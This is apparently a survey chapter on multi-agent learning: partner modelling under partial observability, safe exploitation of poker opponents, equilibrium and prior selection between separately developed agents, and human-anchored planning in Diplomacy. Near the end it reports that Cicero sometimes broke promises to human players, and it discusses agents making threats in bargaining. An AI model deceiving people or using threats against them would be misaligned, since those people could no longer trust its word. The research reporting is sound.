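A cook that sees only nearby squares must track a partner who may be elsewhere in the kitchen. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, study this problem mainly in a burrito-making game where each player sees a seven-by-seven window of squares. Their method, PIP, has two parts.

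The first part builds on GAMMA to improve how it generates new partners from numbers $z$ that summarise recorded behaviour. If the recordings contain only what one player could see, different kinds of behaviour may look alike and get similar values of $z$. Yang and colleagues therefore train a first network on everything that either player could see, then train a second network, which has only one player's view, to match the first network's values closely. The second network generates the partners.

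The second part gives the agent explicit beliefs about where its partner is and what it will do next. During training, the simulator supplies the partner's actual positions and actions as the correct answers. For the location, the network learns to match a mixture,

$$b = 0.4\,g_{\text{true}} + 0.6\,g_{\text{reach}},$$

where $g_{\text{true}}$ is concentrated around the partner's actual position and $g_{\text{reach}}$ covers the squares that the partner could have reached since the agent last saw it. The mixture discourages false certainty about a partner that has been out of view for some time. In deployment, the agent forms these beliefs from its own observations alone.

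The researchers tested PIP in each kitchen with twelve agents it had not trained with. They had given these agents preferences, such as washing plates or avoiding the grill. PIP averaged 249.0 in the open kitchen, compared with 165.5 for the best competing method, and 125.8 in a ring-shaped kitchen, compared with 77.3. In a kitchen where the cooks depended on each other's deliveries, PIP scored 25.4 and the next-best method scored 24.0, a difference well within the margin of error.

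In the open kitchen, GAMMA alone scored 163.3. Adding only better partner generation raised this to 181.6, and adding only beliefs raised it to 183.1. Each gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but adding both raised the score to 249.0. This suggests that an agent benefits more from varied partners when it can keep track of what they are doing. Blanking out a trained agent's beliefs also hurt performance most with the partners that spent the most time out of view.

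Sixty-six people each played with PIP and two competing agents. They scored highest with PIP and ranked it first most often. Yang and colleagues trained a separate agent for every kitchen, so these results don't show how well an agent would play in a kitchen it wasn't trained on. They acknowledge that the correct answers about a partner's position and future actions are easy to get in a simulator but may be hard or impossible to get outside one.

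The retailer faces the same limitation with a supplier's stock levels and other customers. A simulator can reveal these facts during training, and the buyer can learn to infer them from offers and delays. Records of real negotiations seldom include these facts, so the buyer's beliefs would depend on the developer's assumptions about how a supplier with a full warehouse bargains. A supplier's agent that hides its surplus well would mislead the buyer.

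## Hedging between a learned opponent model and an equilibrium strategy

A developer with records of a particular opponent can build a model of that opponent and calculate the best response to it, but that response may lose badly if the model is wrong. In a two-player zero-sum game, the safe alternative is an equilibrium policy, which guarantees at least the value of the game but may win nothing from a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move with equal probability averages zero even against a player who shows rock half the time.

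In 2004 McCracken and Bowling proposed a compromise. The developer first decides how far below the value of the game the agent's expected payoff may fall against the worst opponent. Among the policies that respect this limit, the agent uses the one that earns the most against the model. The calculation was too demanding for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors, and later methods are designed to get the same result with less computation.

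### The restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, obtain the compromise by solving an altered game. They imagine a developer who has a model of an old version of a rival's program and expects the new version to play 75 percent of hands the same way. In the altered game, the opponent must follow the model $\hat{\sigma}$ with probability $p$ and may use any strategy otherwise. The agent never learns whether the opponent is following the model or playing freely. A restricted Nash response is the agent's policy in an equilibrium of this game.

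Since the game is zero-sum, a free opponent does whatever hurts the agent most. The agent therefore maximises

$$p\,U(\pi, \hat{\sigma}) + (1-p)\,\min_{\sigma} U(\pi, \sigma).$$

The first term rewards winning money against the opponent model, and the second penalises exploitability. The result is an equilibrium policy when $p = 0$ and a best response to the model when $p = 1$.

Suppose a model predicts that a rock-paper-scissors opponent will play rock half the time, paper a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. If each round is played for a dollar, rock breaks even on average, paper gains 25 cents a round and scissors loses 25 cents. The best response to the model is therefore to play paper every round, which loses a dollar a round if the opponent actually plays only scissors.

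Let $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$ be the agent's probabilities of showing rock, paper and scissors. Its gain against the model is $(x_P - x_S)/4$. To lose no more than $L$, it needs $x_R - x_S \le L$ against an opponent who always shows paper and $x_P - x_R \le L$ against one who always shows scissors. Adding the two conditions gives $x_P - x_S \le 2L$, so the gain is at most $L/2$. The agent can reach this maximum for $L$ up to $1/3$, where it shows rock a third of the time, paper two thirds of the time and scissors never. To gain more, it has to replace rock with paper, and each extra dollar of possible loss then adds only 1/8 of a dollar to the gain.

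Whether each exchange is worthwhile depends on $p$. The first requires $p/2 > 1-p$, or $p$ above 2/3. The second requires $p/8 > 1-p$, or $p$ above 8/9. At $p = 0.8$ the agent makes only the first exchange, so it plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3.

This policy is part of an equilibrium. When the opponent is free to choose, its best moves are paper and scissors, and in equilibrium it plays them 1/3 and 2/3 of the time. Combined with the model's moves, this gives an overall mix of 6/15 rock, 4/15 paper and 5/15 scissors. Against that mix, rock and paper each earn the agent 1/15 of a dollar on average, while scissors loses money, so the agent has no reason to change.

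A simpler hedge is to flip a biased coin before each round to decide between the best response and the equilibrium policy. To match the restricted response's gain of 1/6, the coin must land on the best response, pure paper, two thirds of the time. The last column gives the results if the opponent switches to 1/4 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/2 scissors.

| Policy | Gain against the model | Largest possible loss | Result after the change |
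|---|---|---|---|
| Pure paper | 1/4 | 1 | −1/4 |
| Coin flip | 1/6 | 2/3 | −1/6 |
| Restricted response, $p = 0.8$ | 1/6 | 1/3 | −1/12 |
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, the coin-flip policy plays paper 7/9 of the time and rock and scissors 1/9 each. It does worse because it sometimes plays scissors, which loses to the modeled opponent, and plays rock too rarely to protect itself against scissors.

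Johanson and colleagues proved that restricted responses are always efficient in this sense. If another policy earned more against the model with no greater possible loss, it would raise the first term of the objective without lowering the second, so the agent would have chosen it. The theorem concerns earnings against the model, which may differ from earnings against the real opponent.

### Tests against other poker programs

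Johanson and colleagues tested the method in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Each player has two hidden cards and shares five public ones. The game has about $10^{18}$ states, so they grouped similar hands and solved a smaller version with 6.45 billion states. To model an opposing program, they typically counted its actions over five million hands.

They calculated counter-strategies to seven programs and played each against all seven and a program close to equilibrium. For the restricted responses, they chose $p$ so that the possible loss in the smaller game was about 100 millibets (thousandths of a small bet) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The table gives winnings for four of the targets. The first number in each cell is the result against the target, and the second is the average over the other seven programs.

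| Target | Best response | Restricted response | Near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137, −167 | 85, 37 | 36, 59 |
| A60 | 2,170, −472 | 582, 7 | 93, 51 |
| A80 | 1,048, −318 | 293, 11 | 41, 58 |
| S1399 | 118, −30 | 112, 50 | 68, 54 |

The restricted responses turned heavy losses against opponents they weren't built for into small average gains, but the near-equilibrium program earned more against those opponents. How sure a developer must be of the opponent depends on how much the response can win. The response to A60 wins 489 millibets more than equilibrium play against A60 and 44 less against the others, so it is worth using if the chance of meeting A60 is more than about one in twelve. For PsOpti4 the threshold is nearly one in three.

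The method also tolerates small changes in the opponent. S1239 and S1399 come from the same algorithm and differ only in how long it ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets from S1239, compared with 106 for S1239's own best response. The restricted response to S1399 won 105, compared with 111 for S1239's own restricted response. So a developer who modelled last month's version of a rival's program would lose little if the new version were this similar.

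The closest test to an encounter with unfamiliar agents used BluffBot and Monash, two competition programs built by other people. Johanson and colleagues prepared counter-strategies to four of their own programs and let a learning algorithm choose among them during matches of 1,000 hands. When choosing among restricted responses, the algorithm won more from BluffBot and Monash than the near-equilibrium program did, but it did poorly when choosing among best responses. The restricted responses apparently exploited weaknesses that many poker programs of the time shared. However, two programs are a small sample, and their developers had no reason to hide the programs' weaknesses.

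### When the model rests on too little data

Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, examined the effect of an imperfect opponent model. Their opponent, based on the program Orange, was slightly too aggressive, and no counter-strategy in the simplified game could win more than 28 millibets per game from it. They built the model from a million games the opponent played against Probe, a trivial program that never folds and calls or raises at random. In situations where they had never seen the opponent act, they assumed it would call.

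The restricted Nash response had three weaknesses in these tests:

- It overfitted. As $p$ rose, the responses won more from the model but markedly less from the real opponent.
- It needed a great deal of data. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising $p$ made the responses both easier to exploit and less profitable, and they could do worse than equilibrium play.
- It needed the right kind of data. A million games of the opponent against itself were useless for building a counter-strategy.

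Self-play data are accurate for the situations the opponent usually reaches. But a counter-strategy often leads to other situations, where the model is based only on the assumption that the opponent calls. Probe's random play forces the opponent into many more situations. A rival's records of negotiations between its own agents could have the same defect as self-play data, since they would not show how those agents respond to offers that none of them makes.

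A single $p$ treats the model as equally reliable everywhere, although an opponent may have acted thousands of times at the start of a hand and only once in some late position. Johanson and Bowling's data biased response sets a separate probability for each situation $s$. In the altered game, the opponent's policy is

$$\sigma(a \mid s) = c(s)\,\hat{\sigma}(a \mid s) + [1 - c(s)]\,\sigma'(a \mid s),$$

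where $\sigma'$ is the policy that the opponent chooses freely and $c(s)$ is the confidence in the model. If $n_s$ is the number of times the opponent has acted in situation $s$, the four versions they tested were:

| Version | Confidence $c(s)$ |
|---|---|
| 1-Step | $c_{\max}$ after one observation, otherwise 0 |
| 10-Step | $c_{\max}$ after ten observations, otherwise 0 |
| 0–10 Linear | rises evenly from 0 to $c_{\max}$ over ten observations |
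| Curve | $c_{\max}\, n_s/(k + n_s)$, with $k = 1$ in the tests |

The developer still chooses the maximum confidence, $c_{\max}$, to balance profit against risk. Without observations, confidence is zero and the agent prepares for the worst opponent, so the model no longer needs a default action.

The 1-Step version still overfitted, so the default action had been only one cause. Another is that frequencies calculated from a handful of observations are unreliable. The other three versions did not overfit even with $c_{\max} = 1$. The linear version worked with any amount of data. After 100 or 1,000 games it gained very little over equilibrium play, but it became only marginally more exploitable as long as $c_{\max}$ was below 1. Data from the opponent's self-play now produced useful counter-strategies, though Probe's data still produced better ones.

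The curve also has a statistical justification. A Bayesian would combine the observations with a prior belief about the opponent, which acts like imaginary earlier observations. Johanson and Bowling proved that, with $c_{\max} = 1$, the curve gives the policy that does best under the least favourable prior worth at most $k$ imaginary observations per situation.

Suppose an opponent has raised in three of four observed cases. With $k = 1$, confidence is 0.8, and the agent prepares for any raising probability between 0.6 and 0.8. But an opponent who raises half the time would raise at least three times in 31 percent of four-case samples, and this range excludes that opponent. A small $k$ therefore gives limited protection against chance. With $k = 4$, the range would be 0.375 to 0.875, which includes that opponent.

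### When folding hides the evidence

Johanson and Bowling's observations revealed both players' cards. In an actual game, a player who folds doesn't show them. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, shows that this can make a model wrong however many hands it uses. If $R$ is the event that the cards are revealed and $s$ includes the opponent's hidden card, the recorded frequency of action $a$ approaches

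$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}\,P(a \mid s).$$

A fold never reveals the hand, so the estimated probability of folding any particular hand is always zero. Suppose strong and weak hands are equally common. One opponent folds 30 percent of its strong hands and 70 percent of its weak ones, while another does the reverse. Both fold half the time, so an observer who counts only public actions can't tell them apart, even though they require different responses. Counting how often the opponent acted in a situation, as data biased responses do, would then increase confidence in a biased estimate.

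Guo's remedy is to play some hands so that any opponent who doesn't fold has to reveal its card. The agent knows how often each card is dealt, so it can subtract the hands in which the opponent continued and work out how often the opponent folded with each card. Each probe must stay within a fixed limit on worst-case loss. A higher limit lets the agent more often reach the situations it wants to observe, but with diminishing returns. With a million hands, the method raised the gain Guo could certify from 0.485 to 0.692 against an opponent who folds too often in the last betting round. The analysis assumes that the opponent's policy stays fixed while the agent collects the data.

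### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted responses limit the average loss in each game, but small losses can add up over a long session. In *Safe opponent exploitation*, Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012) studied repeated games in which the agent should still earn at least the value of the game overall. Their agent, as summarised in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025), tracks its profit from the opponent's mistakes and never risks more than that amount.

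For example, if rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost a dollar to each of the original three, an agent that randomised evenly over those three would gain a dollar whenever the opponent used the fourth. It could then play one round of pure paper, or three rounds of the restricted response in the earlier example, and still average at least zero over the session.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, this rule never lets the agent start exploiting its opponent. Every move has the same expected payoff against a player who randomises evenly, so an opponent who favours rock loses nothing on average until the agent departs from that equilibrium strategy. A guarantee of losing nothing overall therefore rules out exploiting some very predictable opponents, and a developer who wants to exploit them must accept some risk of loss.

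*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* (Wang et al., 2011) relaxes the guarantee so that it holds with high probability instead of always. Wang et al. tested their algorithm in rock-paper-scissors and on a table-tennis robot, which had to prepare for a forehand, a backhand or a ball to the middle before a person served. By learning each person's preferences, the robot returned more serves.

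Safe exploitation is harder in large poker games because nobody has an exact equilibrium policy to fall back on. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) addresses the case where the equilibrium is only approximate.

### Checking the finished strategy

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published in July, combine cautious modelling with a check of each policy before the agent uses it. They call their method CS-RNR, for confidence-scheduled restricted responses. At set points during a match, it goes through four steps:

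1. **Detect deviations.** The agent groups similar situations and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It puts a confidence interval around each frequency, using a type of interval that remains valid however often one checks it. An action counts as a deviation only if its whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. Under the method's statistical assumptions, the chance of even one false alarm in a match against a fixed opponent is at most 5 percent.
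2. **Build a conservative model.** The model assumes the smallest deviation compatible with the interval. If the equilibrium frequency of a raise is 20 percent and the interval runs from 40 to 70 percent, the model adds 20 points to the opponent's tendency to raise. Elsewhere it assumes equilibrium play.
3. **Solve the restricted game.** The agent calculates responses at different values of $p$ from 0 to 0.9, applying $p$ separately at each decision.
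4. **Check the result.** For each finished policy, the agent calculates how much the worst possible opponent could win. It uses the policy only if this loss is within a budget chosen by the developer. If not, it tries a lower $p$.

With $v$ as the value of the game to the agent, the check in the last step is

$$B(\pi) = v - \min_{\sigma} U(\pi, \sigma) \le \varepsilon_{\max}.$$

The opponent model $\hat{\sigma}$ doesn't appear in this formula, so a wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings, but the average loss per hand stays within the budget even against an opponent who knows the policy and adapts to it. These losses can add up over a session. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent could lose an average of 120 chips over 800 hands, which Ganzfried and Sandholm's guarantee would not allow.

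Li and Huang's main test used Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards in three ranks. Each player has one hidden card, and one public card appears between two rounds of betting. They wrote 24 opponents, half of which made one or two glaring mistakes while the rest deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. Matches lasted 800 hands, and the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. The table gives average gains over equilibrium play in the last fifth of the hands.

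| Method | Gain per hand | Opponents exploited | Largest possible loss per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
| Coin flip between best response to the model and equilibrium | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.150 |
| Data biased response with constant $p = 0.5$ | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| All-or-nothing switch | 0.034 | 11 | not checked |

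The all-or-nothing switch plays equilibrium until test hands prove that a best response makes money. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the switch, but the switch is a weak baseline. CS-RNR's lead over the constant data biased response is small, and it earned only 18 percent of what a player with perfect knowledge would have. Its main advantage is that it enforces the budget. The constant response happened to stay within the budget at $p = 0.5$, but exceeded it by 65 percent in a smaller set of matches at $p = 0.7$. The coin flip won slightly more than CS-RNR but risked a loss nearly 14 times the budget.

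Li and Huang then tried adaptive opponents. One calculated a new best response whenever the agent changed its policy. Another pretended to have a weakness and punished the agent for exploiting it. Against this opponent, CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips per hand, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. A third played equilibrium for 400 hands before deviating. The researchers audited 36,000 hands across Leduc, a larger version of Leduc with five ranks, and the bluffing game Liar's Dice. They found no loss beyond the calculated limit, allowing for a small numerical tolerance. Since the limit follows mathematically from the check, the audit mainly confirms that the program implements the method correctly.

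The method is slow to find weaknesses. Confirming that an opponent takes an action 28 percent of the time instead of 10 percent requires around a thousand observations, but 800 hands provide only 40 to 155 for each group of situations. In five-rank Leduc, where all 12 opponents deviated only slightly, CS-RNR confirmed a weakness in none of them after 800 hands, in one after 2,400 and in four after 5,000. By then it had gained an average of 0.007 chips per hand, compared with the 0.38 that a best response would have gained.

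An opponent's glaring mistake doesn't help CS-RNR if it occurs in a rare situation. Li and Huang added three opponents from whom a best response would win at least 1.3 chips per hand, and CS-RNR won nothing from them in 800 hands. It also won an average of only 0.0065 chips per hand from 12 Liar's Dice opponents that were trained with a standard learning algorithm and played close to equilibrium. Another company's well-trained agent may resemble these near-equilibrium opponents more than it resembles the handwritten ones.

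### Opponents who change their policy

A confirmed weakness can disappear when the opponent changes how it plays. *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly different methods recover from such changes in Leduc. It tested two sudden changes of style, a gradual drift over 20 to 40 hands, and a bait-and-switch. An agent counts as recovered once it again earns more than its equilibrium policy for several hands in a row.

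| Method | Gain against weak opponents | Result against the worst opponent | Hands to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.110 | −0.185 | 44.6 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.041 | −0.042 | 28.2 |
| Data biased response | 0.049 | −0.054 | 26.8 |
| SafeAdapt-Poker | 0.072 | −0.013 | 8.9 |

SafeAdapt-Poker limits the total amount by which the agent's policy may depart from equilibrium during a session. It estimates whether a departure is worth making now or a better opportunity will come later. It also compares the opponent's recent actions with its longer record, and returns to equilibrium if the two differ too much. Without this comparison, SafeAdapt-Poker took 24.9 hands to recover, hardly fewer than the data biased response. Most of its speed in recovering therefore comes from detecting that the opponent has changed. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) instead trains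 a network to model and exploit opponents during play, and this network took 17.6 hands to recover in the same test.

The session budget gives a weaker guarantee than Li and Huang's check. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical measure of how different two policies are, and only indirectly limits the money at stake. If a session can end anywhere from a loss of 100 chips to a gain of 100, a budget of 0.01 allows the average result to fall 14 chips below equilibrium play. The good results against the worst opponent come from tests against a chosen set of opponents, so a new opponent could do more damage.

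### Games too large to solve

CS-RNR requires solving the restricted game completely and calculating the worst response exactly. In Leduc poker, solving the game took 6.6 seconds and calculating the worst response took 3 milliseconds. Full Texas Hold'em is far too large for either calculation. Programs for such large games usually look only a few moves ahead and estimate what would follow. The estimate normally assumes that both players act rationally after that point, so it leaves out any later mistakes that the opponent model predicts.

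Milec and colleagues illustrate this problem with a tiny version of Battleship. Each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two board. The opponent always shoots at the top left square last, so hiding the ship there always wins. An earlier method scored 0.25, the value of the game, when it looked one or two opponent moves ahead. It found the winning position only when it looked three moves ahead.

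Their method, Adapting Beyond Depth-limit, keeps using the opponent model after the search stops, when the agent chooses from a short list of policies for the rest of the game. In the branch where the opponent follows the model, the program estimates each policy's result by simulating play between that policy and the model. In the branch where the opponent is free, it also chooses from a list of policies. The method found the winning square with a one-move search. It also found the corresponding square on a five-by-five board, where the game has more than $10^{50}$ possible histories.

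In Leduc, the new method won 4.2 chips from an opponent who folded too often in the second round, while the older method won 1. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the new method won 2.54 and the older one 2.48. The short lists of policies also weaken the protection. With the two policies that Milec and colleagues used in Leduc, the agent remained exploitable even when they set $p$ to favour safety, because the search did not cover everything that a free opponent might do.

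Two other methods for large games favour safety more strongly. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu et al., 2022) starts from a policy for the whole game and searches for exploitative moves during play. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge et al., 2024) requires that trying to exploit an opponent not make the agent itself more exploitable. According to Milec and colleagues, both methods have strong safety guarantees but adapt less, because they don't use the opponent model within the part of the game they are solving.

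All these guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games. With three or more players, an equilibrium policy no longer guarantees its user a minimum result, since the others may change their policies together. In the supply contract, every buyer earns zero against the worst seller, so the second term of the restricted objective is the same for all buying policies, and the calculation returns the best response to the model without any hedge.

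## Anchoring strategic planning to observed behaviour

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is a safe fallback even if the opponent's policy comes from a different equilibrium, but this safety is not guaranteed in mixed-interest games.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives payoffs for the game of chicken that also describe a simple bargaining problem in which each agent can yield or insist.

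| First agent's payoff, second agent's payoff | Second yields | Second insists |
|---|---|---|
| **First yields** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First insists** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In two equilibria, one agent insists and the other yields. In a third, each agent insists a tenth of the time. Suppose two developers train their agents separately, and each agent is equally likely to learn to insist or to yield. Both agents then insist in a quarter of pairings, and the average payoff is −2.5. An agent that always yields never loses more than 1, so insisting is riskier even though it is part of an equilibrium.

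### Choosing an equilibrium and a prior

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) treats developers as the players and the agents they deploy as their moves. Ideally, the deployed agents would produce the best result by some agreed measure of welfare, and no developer would gain by deploying a different design. But many combinations of agents can meet both conditions, so developers who agree on the measure can still deploy mismatched agents, which is known as the equilibrium selection problem.

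Repeated encounters add equilibria, because agents can enforce many divisions of the payoffs by threatening long punishments. In an uneven version of chicken, the first player averages 1.75 and the second 0.5 if they strictly alternate. If the first player yields twelve times for every seven times the second does, both average about 0.9. The second player might demand still more, because it can hurt the first player more than the first can hurt it. An agent trained to regard one of these divisions as fair may punish an agent trained on another.

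The prior selection problem concerns what agents believe before they have evidence. The standard equilibrium for games with private information assumes that all players start from the same probabilities, known as a common prior. Separate developers have no reason to arrive at the same ones. Clifton's example is a threat by an agent that may or may not be able to bind itself to carrying it out. Let $L_{\text{give}}$ be the target's loss from giving in and $L_{\text{threat}}$ its loss if the other agent carries out the threat. If the threatener can bind itself, it carries out the threat when

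$$p_{\text{threatener}} > \frac{L_{\text{give}}}{L_{\text{threat}}} > p_{\text{target}},$$

where each $p$ is the prior probability that agent uses for the threatener's being able to bind itself.

Suppose the target loses 20 by giving in and would lose 100 from the threatened harm, so the ratio is 0.2. The threatener uses a probability of 0.3, assumes the target does too, and commits to the threat because it expects the target to give in. But the target uses 0.1 and refuses, so the threatener carries out the threat. If both had used 0.1, the threatener would have made no threat. If both had used 0.3, the target would have given in. A common prior therefore prevents the harm in this example but can still allow extortion.

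Clifton suggests that developers could at least agree on bargaining procedures for the most dangerous encounters, and on a method for deriving probabilities from data that both sides can see. Averaging the agents' reported beliefs would not work, because the target of a threat gains by understating how seriously it takes the threat.

In the discussion that followed, a researcher who had worked on Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study objected to the emphasis on equilibria and priors. He thought the basic problem was that an agent doesn't know who its partner is, and that solutions that rely on optimal play would fail in practice. He also argued that developers who could coordinate completely might as well deploy a single agent. Another participant replied that developers may be able to agree on some things in advance, but on far fewer than their agents will encounter. On this view, developers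 need both agreements and agents that can handle situations the agreements don't cover. Clifton defended the formal approach partly because it shows that Bayesian reasoning does not remove the problem.

### Planning close to an anchor policy

If the other agent already follows a convention, records of its behaviour can help to choose among equilibria. An anchor policy $\tau$ is a policy imitated from such data. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a planning method, piKL, that seeks high payoffs but penalises departures from the anchor. Each player maximises

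$$U(\pi, \sigma) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the second term is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the player favours actions that are rare under the anchor. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a single decision in which action $a$ has a known value $Q(a)$, the best policy is

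$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, \exp[Q(a)/\lambda]}{\sum_{a'} \tau(a')\, \exp[Q(a')/\lambda]}.$$

Suppose people choose one action 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, but the common action is worth 1 and the rarer one is worth 2. At $\lambda = 10$, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.22, only slightly more often than people do. The probability rises to 0.40 at $\lambda = 1$ and to 0.93 at $\lambda = 0.25$. The agent never takes an action whose anchor probability is zero, however valuable that action is. If the anchor gives every action the same probability, the formula becomes quantal response with a precision of $1/\lambda$.

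The value of an action in a game depends on what the other players do, and they are planning too, so piKL simulates repeated play. In each round, every player calculates how well each action would have done against the others' past choices, applies a version of the formula and samples an action. The final policy is the average over all rounds. Jacob and colleagues proved that this policy's divergence from the anchor is at most proportional to $1/\lambda$ after enough rounds. In two-player zero-sum games, the policy is also close to a Nash equilibrium when $\lambda$ is small.

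The simplified supply contract illustrates how an anchor selects an equilibrium. Suppose that in one market's records, 20 percent of buyers are hard and 30 percent of sellers are pliant. With $\lambda$ at 100 dollars, the regularised game has a single equilibrium, in which the buyer makes the even offer 99 percent of the time. In another market's records, 80 percent of buyers are hard and 80 percent of sellers are pliant. With the same payoffs and $\lambda$, the buyer in that market makes the hard offer 99 percent of the time. At $\lambda = 10$ dollars, the anchor is too weak to select one equilibrium in the first market, which again has two stable equilibria, one close to hard and pliant and the other close to even offers.

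Unlike restricted responses, piKL assumes that other players pursue their own interests while staying close to familiar behaviour. This makes piKL more useful for the supply contract, where a restricted response offers no protection, but piKL gives no guarantee if its assumption is wrong.

### Diplomacy without messages

Researchers have tested piKL most thoroughly in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players represent European powers before the First World War. The players compete for 34 supply centres and give orders to their units simultaneously. A unit can support another player's unit, so players need allies, although only one player can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages and have to signal through their moves.

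Jacob and colleagues compared piKL with pure imitation and with unanchored equilibrium search. They measured how often each method predicted the orders people gave in 226 games, and how well it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. At $\lambda = 0.1$, piKL predicted people about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With only light anchoring, at $\lambda = 0.001$, it beat unanchored search by about 5 percent in score and 6 percent in prediction accuracy. The higher score is what one would expect if knowing the other players' habits helps.

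The advantage was smaller in a varied group. Jacob and colleagues filled all seven seats at random from a pool of eight agents, some imitating people and others searching for equilibria. piKL averaged 32.9 percent of the points, compared with 31.3 percent for the best unanchored agent and 7.9 percent for pure imitation. Most of the improvement over imitation therefore came from planning ahead.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used anchoring during self-play as well. Their agent, Diplodocus, models other players as differing in how closely they follow the human anchor, so it draws a new $\lambda$ for each player in every round of planning. It uses a low $\lambda$ for its own moves, which lets it take a strong but unusual action while still predicting fairly conventional behaviour from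 others. The anchor stays fixed throughout training.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. The four agents were two versions of Diplodocus; DORA, which had learned by self-play without human data; and BRBot, a best response to players who simply imitate people. Each agent played 50 games. The ranks cover the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games. The last column comes from separate games among AI agents.

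| Agent | Average score with people | Rank | Average score with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 | 29% |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 | 18% |
| DORA | 13% | 32 | 13% |

Seven equally good players would each average 14 percent. DORA had beaten people at a two-player version of Diplomacy, so its weakness here probably comes from not knowing the conventions of the larger game. The scores in games with people have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is much clearer in the games among AI agents, where the standard errors are 1 point.

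BRBot's weakness suggests that a developer should not treat the anchor as a complete opponent model. A policy that imitates people makes some blunders that real players avoid, and a best response to that policy learns to rely on those blunders. piKL removes many of them from its predictions because they have low value for the player making them.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies a similar method to Hanabi. It uses piKL with different values of $\lambda$ to model players of varied skill, then trains a partner for them with a penalty for straying from human play. It keeps the human anchor fixed, because an anchor updated along with the agent could drift away from human conventions.

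### Cicero and negotiation

In the usual form of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) presented Cicero, an agent for this version. Cicero combines a planner based on piKL with a language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games.

Messages affect Cicero's plans through the anchor, which is an imitation model's prediction of what people would do after a given conversation. piKL adjusts this prediction according to what each player stands to gain. In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes that England and France stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts that England will probably withdraw, and moves its own forces away. If England replies with hostility, Cicero prepares for an attack. If England agrees on the condition that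 France leave two provinces undefended, Cicero withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are. Once Cicero has chosen its own move and a beneficial move for the other player, its language model writes a message that fits both.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 percent, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4 percent. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The website told users that it had taken part in AI research, but not that an agent was in their game. The five-minute negotiation periods may have hidden some of Cicero's mistakes. Cicero accounted for how its messages would affect the current turn, but not longer relationships.

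*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later found that Cicero's success owed little to persuasion. In the study's 24 games, two to four people played with copies of Cicero and knew that AI agents were present. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves before negotiation and compared them with the final orders. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for Cicero's suggestions to people. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which was indistinguishable from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8.

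People also treated Cicero differently from how they treated each other. They marked about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero (273 messages) and about 2 percent of their messages to people (45 messages) as lies. They suspected 14.4 percent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the share for messages from people. Yet an automatic check found that Cicero broke its promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to one another. This comparison is rough, because only about half of the broken promises the check detected were real.

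Cicero's anchor came from games among people, and people may lie more and trust less when they know they are playing a machine. Cicero planned well enough to keep winning, but this change in behaviour suggests that an anchor can become less accurate even when the other players are still human.

### Anchored self-play in driving

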